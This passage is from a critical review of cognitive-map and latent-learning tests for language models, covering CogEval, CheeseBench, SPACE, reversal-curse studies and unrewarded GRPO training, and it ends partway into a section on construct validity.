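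They suggest that the models succeeded by relying on memorised routes. The short prompts describe in full each path from the lobby to the money, and after a change the model has to alter only one step. This is the most convincing part of the argument. The transition test requires more than recalling a route, because the model must join the start of one route to the end of another. But with both routes in the prompt, it can do this by looking up one sentence after another. Success on the six-room maze is therefore weak evidence for a map, as they say, but it is not evidence that the model lacks one.

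The paper's conclusion is more cautious in the abstract than in the discussion. The abstract says the failures "could be" due to a lack of understanding of the structure, while the discussion reports limited or no ability to form cognitive maps in any model of the time, including GPT-4. The evidence supports the more cautious version. In 2023, GPT-4 could not plan reliably from a written description of a clustered graph, and the experiment could not show whether the failure came from the map or the planning.

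The September 2023 preprint includes a prompt that asks the model to draw a map of the environment in text, which would have been a more direct test. A correct drawing would have shown that the model could put the links together, even if it then planned badly. However, the table of scores has no row for the drawings, and the published paper leaves the prompt out.

### A planner built from several calls to GPT-4

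*Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, by Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, considers whether poor planning caused the failures. It describes a system in which separate calls to GPT-4 handle different jobs, loosely modelled on regions of the human prefrontal cortex. For the graph tasks, one call proposes moves from the current room. A second checks the moves and sends back any that are invalid. Another estimates how many steps remain to the goal, and another determines whether the player has arrived. Ordinary code connects the calls. On most of the tasks, the code also searches two moves ahead along two branches before choosing a move.

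They tested the system on the 15-state graph with three clusters, which had been among the hardest for language models. Each change task had 13 problems, each with a different starting room. In the detour task, one door closed and a new one opened elsewhere. In the reward task, the amounts in the two chests changed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without an invalid move.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with solved examples | GPT-4 with worked reasoning | Modular planner |
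|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 91 | 100 |
| Two-step path | 75 | 74 | 95 | 100 |
| Three-step path | 40 | 74 | 79 | 100 |
| Four-step path | 20 | 42 | 47 | 95 |
| Detour | 54 | 38 | 69 | 85 |
| Reward revaluation | 31 | 54 | 54 | 48 |

The fairest comparison for the planner is with the two middle columns, because its modules also received solved examples. The planner was clearly better on long paths and probably better on detours. On reward revaluation, it did no better than GPT-4 with examples. The gap between 48% and 54% is less than one problem out of 13.

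GPT-4 alone made invalid moves 6% to 18% of the time, depending on the task. Mondal and colleagues write that the planner made none on any of the four tasks, though their table lists 1% on detours. The checking step probably accounts for much of the improvement, since removing it in a different puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, raised invalid moves from 0% to 31%.

Even GPT-4 alone solved 20% of the four-step problems here, more than the near-zero success one cluster away might suggest. With solved examples in the prompt, it solved more than twice as many. A few examples cannot have given GPT-4 a new ability to represent graphs, so at least some of the original failures must have come from how it used the description.

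The order of difficulty also changed. In CogEval, GPT-4 did better on reward revaluation than on detours. Here it did worse on reward revaluation when used alone, with worked reasoning or as part of the planner, and better only when given solved examples. The difference may come from the prompts. Mondal and colleagues first had the model solve a problem with the old rewards and then changed the amounts, so the text already contained a complete route to what was now the wrong chest. Neither study reliably shows which kind of change is hardest for language models.

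*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version in *Nature Communications*, concludes that language models can often perform the parts of planning separately but struggle to coordinate them. The graph results fit this conclusion well, since GPT-4 could usually recognise an invalid move when that was its only task but made such moves when it had to produce a whole route at once. The planner's success does not show that GPT-4 stored a map, because the system finds routes by checking one link at a time against the description and would work just as well if GPT-4 retained nothing between calls.

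## Rodent mazes that language models explore step by step

CogEval's prompts listed every door in the maze before asking for a route, but in some newer tests a language model has to find the doors by exploring, as a rat does. The model makes a move, reads what is now around it, and moves again. Two collections of such tests, CheeseBench and SPACE, take their mazes largely from experiments on rodents and people.

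### Told and explored layouts

A told layout is one the prompt describes in full, while an explored layout is one the subject has to discover by moving around, seeing only what is nearby.

Even the six-room maze would be harder if a model had to explore it. Suppose the rooms have no numbers and look alike, with one door behind and one ahead. A model that takes the left-hand door, finds 10 dollars three rooms later and stops exploring will never find the 50 dollars on the other branch. Rooms 1 and 2 would also have the same description, so the model could distinguish them only by keeping track of its moves.

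*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) describes mazes of this kind, mostly on grids of 3×3 to 8×8 cells. The player never sees the maze and has to keep its own record of walls and passages. Walking into a wall uses up a step.

In other tests, the model explores but a program records the map. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), the model receives the whole 19×21 grid after every move, with question marks for the cells it has not yet seen. The prompt in *Represented but Not Used* (2026) includes an updated list of free and blocked cells and an instruction not to reconstruct the map from earlier messages. A model can do well on these tests without storing any layout, because the prompt always contains one.

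Even recent models can navigate much worse when they have to build the map themselves. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5 on a navigation task when it had only images of the environment, 35.5 when it first made its own map from them, and 97.1 when it received the true map. The model could therefore plan well with an accurate map. Some of the difficulty was in interpreting the images, so the gap might be smaller in text.

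Models may also fail because they explore poorly. In *Theory of Space* (2026), models explore text and visual environments, and at each step they write out a map of the objects they have observed, according to Stanford AI Lab. GPT-5.2 sometimes saw a door early and skipped the rest of the exploration, which left its knowledge incomplete. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that models, including the strongest ones, did poorly in partly hidden grids and often backtracked needlessly. The study's own task therefore showed the model the whole grid.

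### The nine tasks in CheeseBench

Bugaud (2026), in *CheeseBench*, turned nine standard rodent experiments into grids drawn with text characters. Five of them are mazes:

- In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims around a circular pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface.
- In the Barnes maze, it looks for one escape hole among several false ones.
- In the star maze, it finds its way through radiating corridors to a hidden goal.
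- In the T-maze, it chooses between two arms.
- In the radial arm maze, it collects food from four of eight arms without entering any arm twice.

The other four tasks involve pressing the correct lever, crossing a box when a warning signal appears, preferring the side where rewards have appeared, and choosing the option that differs from one seen shortly before.

The model receives the same instructions for all nine tasks. They explain how to move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put, and tell the model to maximise its reward without saying where the reward comes from. Unlike a rat, the model also gets advice to track its position, test hypotheses and plan efficiently.

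In each reply, the model can make up to eight moves and write itself a note of up to 500 characters. By default, the next prompt includes only the last five observations and the moves that went with them, so the note is the only record of anything older. The default view shows the entire layout from above at every turn, so the model does not need to remember the layout, which makes the task a weaker test of memory than it could be. Of the two other views, one shows the model's surroundings and the other imitates a first-person perspective.

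Bugaud tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and seven proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and compared them with three other programs. The first moved at random. The second learned by trial and error, storing a value for each action on each distinct screen. It also recorded which screen followed which, so that it could plan a path back to any goal it had found before. The third read the grid and searched for the shortest path to a visible goal.

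### The scores

| Agent | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 |
| Random moves | 38.0 |
| Trial-and-error learner | 31.2 |

The random program's 38.0% success rate shows how lenient the criterion can be. A trial counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal within a step limit, which ranges from 200 to 500 in the mazes, so an agent can wander a lot and still succeed.

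The trial-and-error learner kept a record of links between screens, which is a graph map, but it scored 0% on all the spatial mazes. It did almost perfectly on the lever and warning-signal tasks, where it needed only to learn which action was rewarded. A system can therefore score low on a CheeseBench maze even if it has a mechanism for storing a map.

The models' scores differed most on the radial arm maze. Claude Opus 4.7 solved it in 100% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90%, compared with 70% for rodents and 10% for the best open-weight model. GPT-4.1 mostly stayed in place and scored 0%. Bugaud interprets the Claude models' higher scores as progress in working memory, the ability to keep track of visited arms. They also show that the weaker models' limit is not inherent to language models.

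Newer models were not better at everything. On the warning-signal task, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded in 95% of trials, while most of the proprietary models succeeded in 10% to 40%.

### How an agent could pass without a map

Simpler ways to get through a maze include memorising a route and following a reactive rule, which is based on what is on the screen now and uses no memory of the layout. The table below applies both to the five mazes.

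| Maze | Memorised route | Reactive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Fails, because the start varies | Passes by heading for the platform's symbol |
| Barnes maze | Passes if the start is fixed | May pass by trying one hole after another |
| Star maze | Passes if the start is fixed | May pass by heading for the goal marker |
| T-maze | Passes if the food stays in one arm | Passes if the rule is always to turn the same way |
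| Radial arm maze | Passes with a fixed tour of the arms | Passes by always entering the next arm round |

In the rodent version of the star maze, the goal is hidden, and an animal can reach it by either place learning or response learning. Bugaud's version replaces the hidden goal with a visible marker. A model with an overhead view can see its own position, the walls and the goal at once. It has to learn that the marker brings a reward and find a way to it, but it can do that by reading the current screen.

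A better version would hide the marker, show only the nearby cells and have no distinctive landmarks near the goal. After training, the model would start from a different arm, as rats did in the cross maze.

The water maze has the same problem. Bugaud lists the hidden goal as a feature the text version preserves, but acknowledges that the platform appears as a symbol in the grid. The search program succeeds every time on tasks with a visible goal, although it learns nothing from one trial to the next.

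The radial arm maze can also be solved without a map. A model can list the arms it has visited in its note, or visit them in order, without knowing where any of them are relative to places outside the maze. Claude Opus 4.7's perfect score is good evidence that it can keep track of a task over many steps, but not that it has formed a cognitive map.

None of the nine tasks closes a familiar path or opens a new one, so CheeseBench includes no shortcut or detour test.

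### Why the rodent comparison is weak

No rodents took the CheeseBench tests, so Bugaud estimated their scores from published learning curves and describes the estimates as rough reference points. For example, mouse researchers usually measure the length of the swim in the water maze, so Bugaud had to estimate how often a trained mouse would reach the platform within the step limit, and settled on 85%. The 70% for the warning-signal task comes from rats that had exercised, while sedentary rats managed about 53%. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because their scores include their first attempts, while the rodent figures describe animals at the end of training.

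The scoring exaggerates the proprietary models' lead over the open-weight models. For each task, Bugaud took a model's best result from the three views and then averaged these over the nine tasks. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the average even if the views are equally difficult, and raises it more when there are fewer trials. A model with a true success rate of 70% in every view would score about 82% on average with 10 trials per view, as most of the proprietary models had, and about 76% with 40, as the open-weight models had in the star maze.

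According to Bugaud, using only the view from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodent figure.

Settings made an even larger difference. In separate runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score ranged from 20% when the model planned 16 moves at a time to 57% when the prompt included only the latest observation and move. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the score from 46.7% to 31.9%. These runs are unreliable, because three that should have used the same default settings scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%. Each average covers 135 trials, and chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large. Bugaud concludes that CheeseBench measures a model together with its interface, which is a general problem when researchers turn an animal experiment into a prompt.

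### Retracing, shortcuts and map sketches in SPACE

SPACE comes closer to testing for a cognitive map because its text version never shows the whole layout. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, built 30 environments from ten layouts used in earlier research, including Tolman's. In the text version, the model first reads a recorded walk as a series of 5×5 grids. Each grid is centred on the walker and marks obstacles with zeros, free cells with ones and landmarks with letters. Consecutive grids overlap, so a careful reader can work out each move and piece together a larger map.

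The model has to combine partial views from a recorded walk whose route it doesn't choose. In the map sketching task, it has to pick the correct map from four options. In route retracing, it starts where the walker started and has to repeat the route, which was the shortest one to the goal. In shortcut discovery, the recorded walk includes detours, and the model has to find a shorter route. In the last two tasks, the model moves one cell at a time and sees a new 5×5 grid after each move.

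Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored the two navigation tasks by success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 otherwise, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the model took. If the shortest path is 10 steps and the model reaches the goal in 20, it scores 0.5 for that attempt. The table gives SPL as a percentage and the share of correct answers for the other tasks, all in the text version.

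| Task | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Mistral 123B | Llama 3 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to a landmark | 66.7 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| Distances to landmarks | 76.5 | 40.2 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| Map sketching | 66.7 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Route retracing | No score | 26.5 | 27.5 | 20.3 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Shortcut discovery | No score | 20.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

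People took only the multiple-choice tasks, because testing them on the navigation tasks would have required meeting in person. The questions were divided among 29 participants, who had to work without pen and paper, while the models could write out their reasoning. People found the text grids hard to follow. With pictures of the same grids, they got every map sketching question right. With text, they beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this task by 15 points, or four or five questions out of 30, which is too few to be sure of much of a difference. They led by much more on directions and distances.

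A high score on route retracing would not have shown that a model had a map, because a model could succeed by memorising the route. If no two places looked alike, it could also use a reactive rule, finding the recorded grid that matched the current one and making the move that followed it. The low scores are more informative, because they show that the models struggled even to copy a route they had just read. Their failure to find shortcuts might have had the same cause.

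A model can also score on the shortcut task without taking a shortcut. If the recorded walk is twice as long as the shortest path, a model that copies it perfectly scores 50, well above GPT-4o's 26.6. GPT-4o did almost as well on this task as on retracing, which suggests that it was not just copying, since copied detours should have lowered its score. A better measure would be how often a model took a successful new route.

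Taking a new route would not prove that the model had a map of the connections. Suppose the recorded walk has 12 moves up, 4 down, 9 left and 3 right. Subtracting opposite moves puts the goal 8 cells up and 6 to the left of the start. A model can head that way and go round obstacles as they appear. This is path integration, which also complicates shortcut tests in animals. The model is also told that the recorded route may contain detours and that it should find a faster one, so the test does not show whether it would look for one unprompted.

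Map sketching is the best of the three tasks for testing whether a model can work out positions. A model that has memorised the list of turns still has to convert it into an arrangement of landmarks. But the wrong maps have randomly altered arrangements, so a model may be able to eliminate them by checking a few pairs of landmarks instead of constructing the whole map. It can also make these checks after reading the question, while the recorded walk is still in the prompt.

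Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked whether the models had misread the grids. On questions about single text grids, GPT-4o averaged about 91% and an earlier version of GPT-4 about 94%. They concluded that the main problem was most likely a lack of spatial cognition. They may be right, but reading one grid is much easier than combining dozens. GPT-4o scored only 77.5% when asked to list the free cells in a grid, and such small errors could add up over a long walk.

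### Newer models on related tests

The published SPACE scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. In another SPACE task, the model is shown an entire text maze with its own position and the goal marked. Even with this complete map, the best model, GPT-4o, completed only 21.5% of the mazes, so poor planning could account for much of its trouble with shortcuts.

Language models have since become much better at planning from a complete map. In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), GPT-4o found a valid path in 80% of attempts on an easy map and in none on two harder ones, while GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on all three. On a set of grid problems from the company Snorkel AI, GPT-4.1 scored 14.55% and GPT-5.4 scored 99%. SPACE's scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, although neither newer test requires a model to find a new route after a partial walk.

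Some newer tests ask models to build knowledge from partial information. In *Thinking on Maps* (2025), models explored map environments and then answered spatial questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than 84% correctly with each prompting method compared. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) includes a harder task similar to map sketching, in which the model turns a written record of a journey into either a grid or a network of links. The grid requires positions, while the network requires only connections, so asking for both from the same record could show whether a model can construct a coordinate map or only a graph map.

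## Latent learning in language models

In the tests described so far, the prompt contained almost everything a language model needed. Blodgett's rats had only their memory of earlier runs, and the closest equivalent for a language model is information stored in its weights. Two research groups have looked for latent learning of this kind and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they use Tolman's term for different things.

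Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, found that a model usually cannot use information for a new goal if it stored that information while pursuing another. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, found that a model improves when it trains on its own answers without anyone grading them. Of the two studies, the first addresses a question much closer to Tolman's.

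### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

Lampinen and colleagues write a training example as a sequence:

[x, t, f(x, t)]

Here x is some information, t is a task and f(x, t) is the correct response. In a maze, x is the maze's name together with what the agent has seen and done there, t is the object it has to reach, and f(x, t) is the best next move. Suppose x is also enough for a second task, t′, which the model has learned to do with other material. They claim that training on the sequence above will generally not let the model produce f(x, t′) later, when x is no longer in its prompt, even if the model could have done t′ correctly while x was there.

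Their example uses the fact that Plato taught Aristotle, and assumes that training presented it only in that order.

| Condition | Prompt | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, in context | Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| Forward, in weights | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| Reversed, in context | Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | Correct |
| Reversed, in weights | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

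A model that can say from memory whom Plato taught has stored the fact. If it can also reverse the fact when it appears in the prompt, but can't say from memory who taught Aristotle, it has both abilities but fails to combine them. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had already named this failure the reversal curse. Lampinen's group treats it as one case of a general lack of latent learning.

The test used small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts, so that nothing learned elsewhere could help. The facts linked 1,000 entities through 20 relations, each with an inverse, such as "contains" and "is a subset of". Training included both directions of nearly all the facts but only the forward direction of 200. The models recalled those 200 facts in the forward direction and could reverse facts presented in context, but scored close to zero when they had to reverse the 200 from memory.

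A second test used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, the training data included the full list of translations but never used certain symbols in a coded message. The models could recite the whole list, but they could encode the unused symbols only when the list was in the prompt.

After training on "room 1 leads to room 3" in the six-room maze, a model with the same limitation could identify where room 1 leads but not which room leads to room 3. That might be enough to walk forward from the lobby, but not to plan a route backwards from the money.

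### The same facts in context and in weights

In an earlier study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of learning in a large commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned the model, or continued its training, on Berglund's descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the training data, the names of the celebrities used in the test always came before their descriptions. The model then had to pick the right name for a description from four options. It scored near zero after fine-tuning, but almost perfectly when the whole training set was in its prompt.

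Random guessing would have scored 25%, so a score near zero means something pushed the model towards wrong answers. The training set also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after the description, and the fine-tuned model always favoured names it had been trained to produce in that position. The test may therefore understate what the model had learned. Similarly, the habit of running to water hid what Walker's thirsty rats knew about the food.

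Fine-tuning and in-context learning differed less when the facts belonged to a larger structure of categories and properties, where fine-tuning led to some correct reversals. If the training text says that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the model can link eagles to birds by association, without reversing the first statement. In-context learning was still better overall, but it helped little when training gave only one fact about a category.

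### Objects passed on the way to other objects

The test closest to Tolman's work uses mazes made of small rooms, in which an agent sees only the 5×5 grid of squares around it. Each maze contains 20 objects. During training, Lampinen and colleagues used 15 of them as goals and never sent the agent to the other five, although it passed them many times. They then told it to go to one of those five.

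The experiment has two versions. In one, the agent sees pictures and learns by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes, some of which appear far more often than others. Each training episode gives it five goals in a row in the same maze. In the other, a transformer reads the maze as text characters and learns to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes. Both agents also have to reproduce or predict what they see, so training does not let them simply ignore the unused objects.

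For comparison, the agents had to reach their familiar goals from new starting points. Performance on the unused objects was much lower than this in both versions. It did not fall to zero as it had with the reversed facts, because an agent that wanders around a maze will sometimes find an object by chance. (The paper plots these scores but does not list them.)

An agent that stored a separate policy for each goal would show this pattern. It would store the route to the blue pyramid but not the route to the red sphere it passed on the way. An agent with a graph map of the maze would do better, since it could look up the sphere's location and find a route there. The result is therefore good evidence that these agents did not form a usable map of each maze in their weights. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which have far more parameters and more varied training.

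Lampinen's group presents the result as a gap between natural and artificial intelligence, and compares the agents with rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty when they explored. But the agents always had a goal. An agent that passes a sphere on its way to a pyramid is more like a thirsty rat that runs past food to reach water, and rats failed most often in experiments with that design. No animals were tested on the gridworld, so the size of the gap is unknown.

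### Bringing an old episode back into the prompt

If models use information in their prompt more flexibly than information stored in their weights, one remedy is to store past experiences separately and add the relevant ones to the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which depends on the hippocampus in people and other animals. The evidence that rats need a hippocampus for latent learning is mixed. In 1968, Daniel Kimble's group found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, but in 1982 the group reported evidence for it.

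To find out how much retrieval could help at best, they used an "oracle" that always supplied at least one useful episode and, in most of the tasks, some irrelevant ones too. With the oracle, the models did very well on the reversed facts and the unused code symbols. They also reached the unused objects in the mazes significantly more often, though much less often than they reached familiar goals.

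Two controls make it unlikely that the extra text alone was responsible. Larger training batches did not help with the facts or the codebooks, and retrieving irrelevant documents did not help with the facts.

The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. In the standard training set for the reversals, one example in eight contained both directions of a fact, so a model could learn to get one from the other. Without these examples, the model with the oracle got only about 12% of the reversals right. A similar change reduced the codebook score to about 6%. In the picture mazes, an agent trained with a single goal per episode failed to reach the unused objects even with retrieval, presumably because it had no chance within an episode to learn to reuse what it had just seen. Using 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also badly reduced its performance.

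Success with retrieval does not show that an agent formed a map. In the text mazes, the oracle supplied only routes that ran through the same maze, included the object, and started at or near the agent's position. The agent could do well by copying an old route until the object came into view. The oracle also identified which of many past experiences were relevant to the new goal, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

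Another remedy is to work out the missing inferences during training. In their earlier study, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in context and write reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. With these additions, the fine-tuned model performed about as well on the fictional celebrities as the model with everything in its prompt. This is useful in practice, but it makes the test less informative about latent learning, because the model may have practised the answer being tested. Someone also has to guess in advance which conclusions will be needed.

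### How far newer work changes the picture

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that hide some of the words in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods largely fix the reversal curse in some tests. On the fictional celebrities, one model reached 86.4% accuracy and another 45.0%. But accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, so the models succeeded only if they had practised producing it.

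Inside the models, a fact and its reversal also appeared to be stored separately, with no closer connection than some other pairs of facts. This would be like memorising the way out of a maze and the way back as separate routes. The analysis tested only for simple, linear connections, so it could have missed a more complicated one.

Some studies have had more success with learning in weights. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. The curse is therefore not an unavoidable result of next-token prediction. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), models trained on a function's code could later execute it.

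Berglund's group also trained models on separate statements that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. When later prompted to reply as Latent's AI, the models could do so in German. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a chain of associations may be enough to explain this, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. The first objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to Tolman and Gleitman's rats, which avoided the arm leading to the shock box. Linking two associations should therefore count as latent learning in models if it does in rats.

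Current models have much less trouble with reversals of real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could complete in their original context. When it reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. These facts may well have appeared in both directions in the training data, so this is not a clean test of latent learning.

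In multiple-choice tests, the models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the connection in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. A simpler possibility is that a model can start from each of the four names in the prompt and check what it has learned in the forward direction. A chain of thought could help in the same way, by suggesting candidates and then checking them. However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reasoning does not guarantee that a model can retrieve a stored fact in the reverse direction.

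### Training on answers that nobody has graded

Xiong and colleagues approached latent learning by changing GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning. In ordinary GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and a program rewards the correct ones. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 1.73, and the advantage of each other answer is about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

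In the unrewarded phase, Xiong's group sets the advantage of every answer to 1. The objective for each token becomes:

min(ρ, 1 + ε) − β × KL

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The cap 1 + ε removes any benefit from raising that probability too far in one update. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, normally the one training started from, and β sets the penalty for moving. The signal contains no information about which answers are correct. In a second phase, the researchers restore the normal rewards.

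Giving every answer an advantage of 1 treats each as better than average, as if a rat found food at the end of every alley. This is not quite the same as withholding reward. If every answer in an ordinary group received no reward, each reward would equal the group mean, and training would not push the model towards any of the answers.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | After unrewarded phase | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded, then rewards |
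|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved without rewards, and all six scored slightly higher after two-phase training than after training with rewards throughout. Each final difference is too small to mean much on its own. The two-phase Llama 8B's lead of 0.7 points depends on two extra correct answers on AIME24, a competition with 30 problems. Without that test, it would have been slightly behind. The paper reports the best average that each model reached, which favours scores that were high by chance. It also lists 500 steps for each kind of training, so the two-phase models may have trained for longer.

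Xiong's group also trained models to operate apps and websites. Training without rewards improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a lot. On one test, for example, its accuracy at choosing the right type of action rose from 38.3% to 67.3%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved by only 2 points on the same measure and got slightly worse on several others.

### Whether this is Tolman's phenomenon

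Xiong and colleagues say that their results confirm latent learning in language models, but the resemblance to the rat experiments is fairly superficial. The maths problems have no layout that a model could explore in one phase and use in the next. The goal also stays the same, since the model answers maths problems both before and after the rewards appear. The models also improved visibly before any reward, whereas Tolman and Honzik's rats improved very little until they found food. A sudden catch-up soon after the rewards began would be a closer parallel, but the paper's tables give only best scores and do not show how quickly the models improved.

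A more likely explanation is that training strengthened habits the models already had. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call a related process sharpening, in which a model shifts probability towards answers it already rates highly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise. If training makes it give its most common answer nearly every time, its score on that problem approaches 100%, although it has learned no new mathematics.

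Oertell, Zhan and colleagues showed that GRPO can have this effect without useful rewards. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was initially more likely. On maths problems, random rewards made the model better in one run and worse in another. They tested random rewards rather than a fixed advantage, so their result makes sharpening plausible here but does not prove it.

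In other experiments, reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains to memorised test answers, which training made the model more likely to retrieve. Memorisation is probably not the main explanation for Xiong's results, because the largest maths gains were in Llama models, which show much less sign of having memorised the test.

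Another possible explanation for some of Llama 8B's gain is that it began presenting answers in a form that the grading program could read. The model started at 23.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, below the 26.8% of the much smaller Llama 1B. Even after the unrewarded phase, it scored only 64.4% in Xiong's tests. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives it 84.5% on the same problems when the prompt includes eight worked examples. The prompts differ, but the original model could clearly solve many more of the problems than its starting score indicates. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similarly low starting scores in most of the seven papers they examined on reinforcement learning for language models.

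The objective may also unintentionally favour short answers. Its full version divides each answer's total by the answer's length, so a token in a 100-token answer gets four times the weight of a token in a 400-token answer. With every advantage at 1, the first update on average favours shorter answers. This alone could help a model that tends to ramble until it reaches the length limit. The paper does not report answer lengths, which would make this easy to check.

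Xiong and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the unrewarded phase should help. They show that, for each token, the best update under their objective is

π*(token) = min( (1 + ε) π_old(token), τ π_ref(token) )

where π_old is the model that wrote the answers, π_ref is the reference model, and τ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They then prove that the updated model is at least as good as the reference model, provided that π_old / π_ref never falls as a token's "latent utility" (its unobserved usefulness) rises. In other words, the proof assumes that the model has not shifted probability from more useful tokens to less useful ones, which is a large part of what it needs to explain.

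The argument also shows no improvement at the first update if the reference model is the original model. π_old and π_ref are then identical, so the formula gives τ = 1 and returns the original model unchanged. The result is "at least as good" only because it is the same model. In real training, random variation in the sampled answers and the division by length do change the model, but the proof leaves out both.

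To estimate how much of the gain is sharpening, researchers could ask the original model each question many times, with a prompt that makes the answer format clear, and take its most common answer. If those answers scored as well as the model's answers after unrewarded training, researchers would not need to assume that the training had taught the model anything new.

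## What changes when an animal experiment becomes a prompt

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Momennejad and colleagues argue that their prompts have it because they are based on human experiments in which psychologists had already established it. But those experiments were informative only under certain conditions, and a prompt can break all of them. The subject had to learn the maze by moving through it, without being able to review its earlier experience. It had to make the test choice without having practised it, and it had to want the reward. The experiment had to be new to it, and nothing in the surroundings could reveal the answer.

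### Learning from a description

In the human experiments, people encountered the states one at a time and took the test only after they had shown signs of learning. The language models read a description instead. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge this difference but think their design handles it adequately, because both people and models had to identify the goal and infer a policy for reaching it.

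The six-room prompt leaves out the effects of practice. It describes one walk along each branch, while people in the 2017 castle task trained over dozens of runs. After only two walks, a model-free learner would have learned no value for rooms 1 and 2, so it would have to guess in the lobby even before anything changed. Revaluation tests are meant to check whether new information overrides an old habit, but this prompt creates hardly any habit to override.

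The prompts also include no check that the model has learned the task. The castle study excluded people who had not learned it, but a model that misreads one door stays in the data. Researchers can easily add a check by asking about each door in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answers don't help the model in the test.

*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the way a model learns a structure matters. The study tested GPT-4o on transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Like planning a new route, this requires joining links the subject has met only separately. In three conditions, the prompt listed six comparisons among seven items. In a fourth, GPT-4o learned from feedback, as an animal would. In each of 60 trials, it chose between two words and found out whether it was right.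 It then had to choose between words it had never seen together.

| What GPT-4o had to put in order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
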